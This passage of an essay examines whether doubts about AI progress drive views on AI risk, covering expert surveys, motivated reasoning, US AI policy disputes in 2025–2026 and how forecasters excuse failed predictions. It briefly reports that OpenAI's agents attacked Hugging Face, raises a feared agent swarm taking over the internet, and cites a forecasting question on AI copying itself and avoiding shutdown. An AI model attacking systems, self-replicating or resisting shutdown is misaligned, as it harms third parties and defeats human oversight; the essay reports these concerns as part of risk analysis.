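The median expert therefore considers AI five times as dangerous this century if progress is rapid, so expected capability does matter. But even in the slow scenario, a 2 percent chance of losing more than 800 million people is an expected loss of at least 16 million lives. A complete stall might be safer than the slow scenario, in which AI still improves. The figures come from asking the same people about two imagined futures, so we can't tell from them whether experts who expect faster progress worry more than their colleagues do.

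### How unlikely a danger must be

Nobody can be certain that progress will stop before AI becomes dangerous, especially after so many failed forecasts of a stall. Anyone who rejects precautions because they expect a stall must therefore also assume that people can ignore a danger they think unlikely.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that doubting AI's abilities is not enough reason to dismiss its risks, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone,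 Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

In a simple calculation, a precaution is worth taking if

p × d × r × L > C

where p is the chance that AI becomes dangerously capable, d is how much that would raise the chance of a catastrophe, r is the share of the added risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss in a catastrophe and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that progress will be slow, so p is 0.1. In the experts' median forecasts, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe this century. A precaution that removed a tenth of the added risk would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points (0.1 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.0008). With 800 million lives at stake, it would save 640,000 lives on average. Someone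 99 percent sure of slow progress should still expect it to save 64,000.

The least certain number in this calculation is r, because nobody knows how well most proposed precautions would work, and a bad rule could even increase the danger. A skeptic could accept the calculation and still prefer to wait. If dangerous AI were 20 years away and a safety rule took two years to write, governments could learn a lot before acting. But waiting relies on a prediction of when dangerous AI will arrive, and both skeptics and optimists have often been wrong about timing.

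Price considers the objection that his principle could forbid almost anything if someone imagined a terrible enough outcome. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### Disliking the conclusion or the remedy

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard psychological account of how wishes affect beliefs. People who want to be accurate use the reasoning methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it, which affects what they remember and how they evaluate evidence. They still can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable.

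People can easily find reasonable justifications for opposite views of AI. In OpenAI's data, for example, its research agents appear to have made little progress in 2026 when measured at an 80 percent success rate but rapid progress at 50 percent, so people can cite whichever result supports their view.

Fear can also make a conclusion unwelcome. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction mobilize people less than warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also blame a tendency to underestimate exponential growth, an honest error that would lead people to expect too little from AI even without wishful thinking.

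People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) describes a climate experiment in which American participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated a policy to address it. Among Republicans, 22 percent believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

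The crime study found a similar effect among liberals. When the proposed solution to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happened.

None of this research concerned AI, and the experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If each climate group had 30 Republicans, for example, the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percentage points. Republicans may also have had a less irrational reason to trust the science less, because they assumed that a message recommending a carbon tax came from political opponents.

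Researchers could test for solution aversion about AI by showing all participants the same forecast of rapid progress, proposing government licensing to some and private investment in defenses to others, and asking how likely the forecast was to come true. Nobody seems to have done this. If the effect exists, it might not be limited to opponents of regulation. A critic of large companies might doubt rapid progress when the proposed remedy is to give AI executives more influence over policy.

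### What worried and unworried forecasters disagreed about

The most direct evidence on whether doubts about AI's capabilities explain disagreements about its risks comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate the reasons together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant 31.

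Skeptical and worried participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Over two months, the median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent, still about 170 times as high as the skeptic's. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed this to the greater attention policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4.

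Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars about these projects. About 34 percent said that beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

Like the worried group, the skeptics expected AI to keep advancing. Their median forecast was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, compared with 88 percent in the worried group. The groups disagreed more about what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society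 would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' views closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points. Learning about progress in many other capabilities would reduce it even less. Someone who dismissed the danger only because they doubted AI's abilities should become much more concerned on seeing such progress, so these skeptics evidently had other reasons.

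Not all the skeptics opposed precautions. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common the stall argument is among politicians or the public. Rosenberg and colleagues left open the possibility that motivated reasoning had kept the groups from agreeing.

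### Skeptics who support regulation

The best-developed skeptical view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Companies have to reorganize their work to benefit from a new technology, and hospitals and other organizations where mistakes are dangerous adopt it slowly. Even if models improve quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects on society to take decades. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system power, and expect people to stay in control as more jobs consist of supervising AI.

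They recommend resilience, meaning policies that help society limit harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and make a failure at any one of them more serious. They would put many defenses outside the model. For example, a chatbot asked to write an email usually can't detect whether the sender is a criminal, but an email provider can filter out fraud.

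Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Price answers this kind of objection by arguing that risk managers often have to work with rough expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. Slow adoption gives governments time to notice harms and respond, but it offers less protection against a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

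The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are much more doubtful about AI's abilities. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* describes chatbots as machines that produce text without understanding it. In 2023, they had argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Since these harms come from systems already in use, governments would need to act even if AI never improved again. Belsunces Gonçalves, who also questions whether AGI is feasible, objects that promises of AGI make regulation seem obsolete and make private companies seem the rightful guardians of humanity's future.

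Gary Marcus is another skeptic who takes AI's risks seriously. Although he has long favored a rival approach to AI, he told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should review the safety of AI systems before their wide release. He worries about the methods he doubts because companies are selling unreliable systems to millions of people.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

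If warnings about extinction crowd out concern for present harms, people who care about those harms have a reason to play down AI's future abilities. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether the warnings have this effect, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines and introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

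People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It had no consistent effect on their concern about immediate harms.

The second experiment gave some support to Bender and Hanna. People who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough to produce three or four false positives at the usual threshold for significance. After they adjusted for this, the drop fell just short of significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

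The experiments measured individuals' opinions after they read a few headlines. Bender and Hanna are also concerned about legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose which of the two kinds of risk to focus on, even if the public can worry about both.

### Motives on the worried side

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this research as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The results are too mixed to justify such a firm conclusion, and people who worry about extinction have an obvious reason to welcome them.

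It is less obvious why people who fear AI would favor evidence of rapid progress, since a stall would be good news for them. They might if they also wanted to be right, or wanted others to take the danger seriously. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested a stronger motive, which is that AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right. A superforecaster, in the commenter's view, would lose little by conceding that the risk was 2 or 3 percent.

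There is also some evidence of bias among people worried about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) analyzed a larger forecasting tournament held in 2022. The participants most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues think people may search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. But someone who sincerely expected a disaster in 2060 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

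Superforecasters, the more skeptical group, made larger errors than experts about AI's near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI then made on four tests, while experts had given it 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts at 8.6 percent. Yet across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.

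## Slowdown claims in AI policy disputes

Claims about the pace of AI can be strategic arguments, meaning that people choose them for their effect on a decision, such as whether to pass a law. An official who opposes a safety law might stress that AI is improving more slowly than people feared, while a company that wants the law might stress that it is improving faster. Either claim can still be sincere and true, just as a defense lawyer can tell the truth while presenting only the facts that help the client.

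Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both include people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a slowdown, so an estimate of the pace of progress doesn't settle what the law should be.

| | Wants more regulation | Wants less regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expects fast progress | Dario Amodei proposed legal limits on the pace of AI development in 2026 | Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In May he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" |
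| Expects slower progress | Gary Marcus, who doubts that scaling is enough, told senators in 2023 that the government should review AI systems before wide release | White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan dismissed fears of imminent AGI in August 2025 |

Altman had taken a different position on regulation two years earlier. In May 2023 he told senators that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI. He expected rapid progress both times, so something other than his forecast must have changed his mind about the law.

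### The White House after GPT-5

On August 9, 2025, two days after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Sacks, a technology investor, was then the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency.

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints a post in which Sacks wrote that the "doomers" had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specializing in different skills. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". But he praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" rather than saying that AI had stalled,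 and he warned that the situation could change.

Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had good evidence that no company was pulling far ahead of the others, but companies can overtake each other whether progress is fast or slow. Suppose two companies each improve by 15 points a year and release one model a year, six months apart. Each new model will beat the rival's latest by 7.5 points. If both improved by 30 points a year, they would still overtake each other every six months, but by 15 points.

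Krishnan's claim was too strong for the evidence. Suppose someone had put the chance of AGI within three years at 20 percent, and thought a launch as modest as GPT-5's was half as likely if AGI was that close as if it wasn't. The launch should have lowered their estimate to about 11 percent. That is a big drop, but a government facing an 11 percent chance of AGI that soon would still want a plan for it.

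The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs Marginal Revolution, agreed with Sacks, although he was pleased with GPT-5 and thought it counted against only the more extreme scenarios. A commentator called Prinz replied to Krishnan that OpenAI had merely chosen to call a cheap, fast model GPT-5, and could have used the name for o3 months earlier or saved it for the unreleased model that had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* made a similar complaint about the name and predicted that policymakers would adopt the story of a slowdown, which would make preparing for transformative AI seem less urgent.

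### State laws and chip exports

The administration had chosen its policies before GPT-5 came out. In July 2025, Sacks co-signed its AI Action Plan, which promoted data-center construction, open models and exports of American AI. That month the administration also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. GPT-5's disappointing launch in August gave Sacks and Krishnan a new argument for these decisions.

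Sacks had held his opinion for some time, however. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast in May 2025 that superintelligence and job losses were "legitimate things to worry about" but that people had exaggerated them far beyond the evidence. So although the August post was convenient, it was probably sincere.

His claim mattered less than one might expect in the dispute over preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general objected in a letter to Congress. They pointed to state laws on deepfakes, AI-generated explicit images and software that sets rents, all of which concerned AI already in use, so they didn't need to predict how fast AI would improve.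 Amodei did rely on a prediction when he opposed the ban in *The New York Times* that June, arguing that AI was advancing "head-spinningly fast", so ten years was far too long to prevent states from acting. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.

President Trump tried again to override state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He set up a task force to challenge them in court and told Sacks to help draft a federal replacement. He wrote that the technological revolution was in its earliest days, that the country was racing its adversaries, and that 50 sets of state rules would hold American companies back. He did not repeat Sacks's August argument that AI was turning out to be less dangerous than people had feared.

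The pace of progress is more relevant to chip exports. A chip sold to China today could help build AGI if AGI is two years away, but if it is 20 years away, the chip will be obsolete long before then, and the seller's revenue and market share matter more. In March 2025, Anthropic said in a submission to the White House that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for tighter export controls. If Krishnan was right that AGI was not imminent, the case for those controls was weaker. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

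### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

By mid-2026, the best-known people who cited the pace of AI in policy disputes wanted to slow it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman then said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

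A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the effort in similarly conditional terms, saying in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

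In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published that September, Amodei said the time had come to slow AI development. He cited faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He didn't want to halt training. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

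Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

Companies that want to slow down may still ask for government help because each is afraid to do it alone. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. A law that penalized racing by more than 1 would make slowing down the better choice for both.

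Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, disputed this. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his September 13 reply, in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He said their companies had a duopoly on the most capable AI, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He also thought lawsuits and lost customers already punished companies for dangerous models. In terms of the example, he was saying that the penalty for racing was already greater than 1.

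Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has also warned that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. Sacks had argued in 2025 that AI was not progressing fast enough to justify the doomers' fears, but Trump argued for light regulation in 2026 because AI had to keep progressing fast.

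### Anthropic's proposed speed limit

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a more detailed plan than OpenAI's proposed limits on superhuman AI. He called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. He also wanted a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule tying further gains in capability to progress on safety. Under his plan, authorities could block the training or use of a model that exceeded certain limits without matching safeguards.

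The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. If a company finishes a new model every 180 days and normally puts it to work on the next one immediately, it would lose 8 percent of the time each model could spend on this work with a 14-day wait, and between a third and a half with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

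Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules. The liability position answers one of Sacks's complaints from September, that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability.

Others who expect rapid progress think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI.

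### Are the companies protecting themselves?

Critics suspect AI companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit themselves, often by keeping competitors out. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he mocked a proposed testing body as a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices where drivers queue for licenses.

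The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with Amodei's rules. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The same fee would take half the revenue of a rival that makes $400 million a year. But Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies, so most startups would be exempt until their models were among the most capable. A smaller company might also find a cheaper evaluator.

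The magazine also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

Some critics who want regulation also distrust Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to letting the industry police itself. The AI Now Institute, which favors stronger regulation, argues that claims about AGI have become central to AI companies' pitch to investors.

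Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation even when critics accused it of hype and regulatory capture. He asked the Senate for mandatory testing in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had no lead to protect. The company has also denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models, which are among its cheapest competitors. None of this rules out self-interest now, since a rule Amodei sincerely wanted in 2023 could protect Anthropic's lead in 2026.

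### Whether estimates follow the policy question

A forecaster arguing strategically may change an estimate when the policy question changes, even without new evidence. In 2025, Sacks described "5 major American companies vigorously competing" while arguing that nobody needed to fear a single dominant AI. In 2026, he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly while arguing that they could slow down by themselves. Each description suited his argument at the time, but the market had also changed. Alberto, who takes Amodei's worries at face value, also thinks the two companies dominate the frontier.

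Sacks's argument about China is harder to defend. In August 2026 he said that testing models before release would slow America so much that China would win. A few weeks later he told the two leading companies to slow down if they thought it necessary, though he acknowledged that China was unlikely to join an agreement. A voluntary slowdown would also give China time to catch up. His position is more consistent if he mainly objects to government approval rather than to delay.

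Amodei has claimed rapid progress in every dispute. He did so in 2025 over state laws. In June 2026, before he called for a slowdown, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace". This consistency is only weak evidence of sincerity, because he was asking for stricter rules each time. His 2023 opposition to a pause is better evidence, because he expected rapid progress then without asking for a slowdown.

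Amodei's September claim that progress had sped up sharply is the most doubtful. It was new, it backed a new proposal, and public data gave it little support. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising at about its usual rate, and Anthropic itself reported no sustained doubling of its development speed that month. He may have relied on unpublished results, but outsiders can't check those.

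### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave investors and the government the same warning that AI might improve too fast for its safety measures, Boston 25 News reports. Telling them different things would have been another sign of strategy. The company had an incentive to tell investors about rapid progress, since it was reportedly preparing to describe a potential market of more than $30 trillion. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might not keep up.

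Anthropic was less consistent about what it would do in response. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company told investors it would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. About five weeks later, it postponed training its next model, although no competitor had agreed to do the same. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

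Anthropic turned out to be more cautious than it had told investors, so this inconsistency doesn't fit the usual suspicion that companies promise caution to the public and speed to investors. The delay also didn't obviously reduce investors' support. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, but they rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If investors reward a short slowdown, announcing one is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a longer and more expensive one.

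## How forecasters explain failed predictions

After a prediction fails, a forecaster can become less sure of the theory behind it, or can keep the same estimate and explain why the failure doesn't count against the theory. Philip Tetlock, whose long study of political experts found them overconfident, called such an explanation a belief-system defense. A forecaster who always has one can predict AI stagnation every year without ever doubting the theory.

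### Seven ways to explain a miss

In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union what would happen there over the next five years. Some expected the Communist Party to become more authoritarian. Around the same time, some specialists on South Africa told him that white minority rule would continue or grow harsher. Both predictions failed, but when Tetlock questioned the experts again, many said they had almost been right. Some argued that the Party would have become more authoritarian if the hardliners' coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 had succeeded. Others said that white minority rule might have continued in South Africa without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

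Tetlock analyzed replies like these in a 1998 paper and returned to them in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. LeCompte's review of the book, which has the same title, lists seven defenses. The table matches them to statements about AI, with a dash where a clear example is hard to find.

| Defense | Closest statement about AI |
|---|---|
| The forecast's conditions were not met, or people tested the wrong thing | Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast about radiologists had meant only image analysis |
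| An outside shock intervened | Marcus wrote in 2025 that pure scaling had failed and that test-time compute was the next thing to scale |
| It almost happened | — |
| It is only late | Marcus wrote in November 2026 that inflated valuations had lasted "longer than I expected" |
| Nobody can predict such things | In the same article, he said he couldn't tell when investors would notice the problem |
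| It was the right mistake to make | — |
| Unlikely things happen | — |

An outside shock only loosely explains failed predictions of AI stagnation. Reasoning models came from the same companies whose progress was in question, so a skeptic can't treat them as an accident from outside the field.

Tetlock accepted that any of these defenses could be correct. The Moscow coup, for example, might have succeeded. But the experts who had been most confident before a failure used the most defenses after it, and those who defended themselves strongly tended to stay confident, while the others became less sure. This doesn't prove that the defenses preserved their confidence, since a stubborn person might make excuses and also refuse to change their mind.

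The heaviest users also had a high need for closure: they wanted quick, definite answers and held on to them. Tetlock measured this with a questionnaire and by judging experts' explanations of whether the 20th century had to be so violent. Both methods gave similar results. His 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* reports that experts who strongly preferred simple theories were more overconfident and clung more to old beliefs.

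LeCompte reports that Tetlock's hedgehogs revised their views by only 19 percent of the warranted amount after a failed forecast, but by 80 percent after a successful one. Foxes revised theirs by about 60 percent of the warranted amount in both cases.

This difference can make a hedgehog more confident even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure that deep learning is near its limits. A disappointing launch that is twice as likely if the theory is true should raise their confidence to 75 percent, and an equally strong result against the theory should bring it back to 60. At Tetlock's rates, a hedgehog's confidence would rise to 72 percent and then fall only to 69, while a fox's would rise to 69 and fall to about 59. AI produces many results of both kinds, so after several years the hedgehog could be almost certain. A hedgehog who started out believing in scaling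 would become just as certain that deep learning is not near its limits.

Experts also resisted the suggestion that they had almost been wrong. Some scholars believe that countries always combine against one that becomes too powerful, and that Hitler was therefore bound to lose. Tetlock asked experts to suppose that Germany had kept bombing British airbases and radar stations and won the Battle of Britain. Those committed to the theory were more skeptical of such scenarios than other experts, and most often objected that the different event wouldn't have changed the eventual outcome much.

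Optimists about AI face a similar question about whether progress would have stalled if nobody had made reasoning models work in 2024. They may reply, perhaps correctly, that researchers would have found another way, but they would need evidence for this, just as a skeptic would need evidence that AI had nearly stalled.

### The flying saucer study

A more famous study seems to show that failure makes believers more determined. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a flood would strike on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter secretly joined her group with several paid observers. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they wrote that when nothing happened, committed members kept their faith and tried much harder to win converts. The case helped launch Festinger's theory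 of cognitive dissonance, which says that conflicting beliefs cause discomfort that people try to reduce.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the main claims of *When Prophecy Fails* were false. If they were true, a strongly committed skeptic might predict a stall more loudly after each miss. But Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. A leading member, Charles Laughead, published Martin's warning in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings, and the researchers' notes describe members pressing teenage visitors to believe. The group dissolved after the prediction failed. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 later volumes of her teachings neither defend nor describe the prediction.

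The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message saying the group's goodness had saved the world. The book treats that message as the believers' own way of coping.

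According to Kelly, researchers who later studied a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses did not find the predicted surge in recruiting. He also thinks scholars have overestimated how many groups survive a failed prophecy, because surviving groups are easier to find and study. The same problem affects impressions of AI forecasters, since someone who wrongly predicted a stall once and then dropped the subject is much less visible than someone who writes about it every month.

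The historian Aaron Gulyas says in The Debrief's *“Alarm Bells Went Off”* that flaws in Festinger's study don't undermine the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think. He would have liked Kelly to pay more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy, because Festinger and his colleagues had used that standard for other religious groups.

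The two men are partly talking about different beliefs. Martin gave up a prediction for a specific date but kept her general view of the world. AI forecasters can likewise drop the claim that progress will stop this year and still believe that deep learning lacks something essential. This is reasonable if other evidence supports the general view. The saucer story, even in its corrected form, therefore can't show whether a particular forecaster is making excuses.

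### Telling a correction from a defense

Three questions help to separate a legitimate correction from an excuse:

1. Did the forecaster state the condition beforehand?
2. Would the forecaster accept the same explanation from an opponent?
3. Is the forecaster less confident next time?

Forecasters need to state their conditions beforehand because a probability already allows for surprises. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a stall within a year has left 10 percent for everything that might prevent one, including new methods. Suppose they are 80 percent sure of the theory behind the forecast, and a stall has only a 20 percent chance under the rival theory. A year without a stall should reduce their confidence in the theory to 33 percent (0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33). Blaming a new method afterward shouldn't make the drop smaller. If they had said at the start that the forecast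 applied only if no new method appeared, they could have withdrawn it when one did and stayed at 80 percent.

Bad luck can also explain a single failed prediction, but not a group of experts being wrong much more often than they expected. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that things experts were 90 percent sure of happened about 70 percent of the time. If their confidence had been justified, they would have been wrong about once in ten predictions, but they were wrong about three times.

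Some excuses for failed predictions sound fair until one asks whether an opponent could use them too. LeCompte reports that experts who defended their own failed predictions as nearly right didn't always accept that defense from their rivals. A skeptic who says that AI progress from scaling would have stalled without reasoning models should also consider an optimist's claim that AI would have replaced radiologists without insurers and medical rules. Both are claims about what would have happened under different conditions.

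Forecasters can prepare for failure by imagining it in advance. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to think of ways the Cuban Missile Crisis could have ended differently, and the experts became less convinced that its peaceful ending was inevitable. But imagining a scenario vividly also makes it seem more likely. In Tetlock's book, the probabilities that experts gave to competing scenarios could add up to well over 100 percent, and foxes made this error most. Someone who gives 40 percent to a stall, 50 percent to steady progress and 40 percent to explosive progress has to scale these down to about 31, 38 and 31 percent so that they total 100.

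Another reason to write forecasts down is that people misremember them. The experts Tetlock studied remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' as less accurate. Readers therefore need the original wording to judge a forecaster's explanation.

### Gary Marcus from 2022 to 2026

Gary Marcus has written so much that readers can check his later accounts against his original claims. The title of his March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was broader than its central argument, which was that scaling might stop working and would not produce comprehension. Industry leaders ridiculed him. Sam Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Elon Musk was still sharing a joke about the supposed wall in June 2024. Public mockery makes it harder to admit a mistake later.

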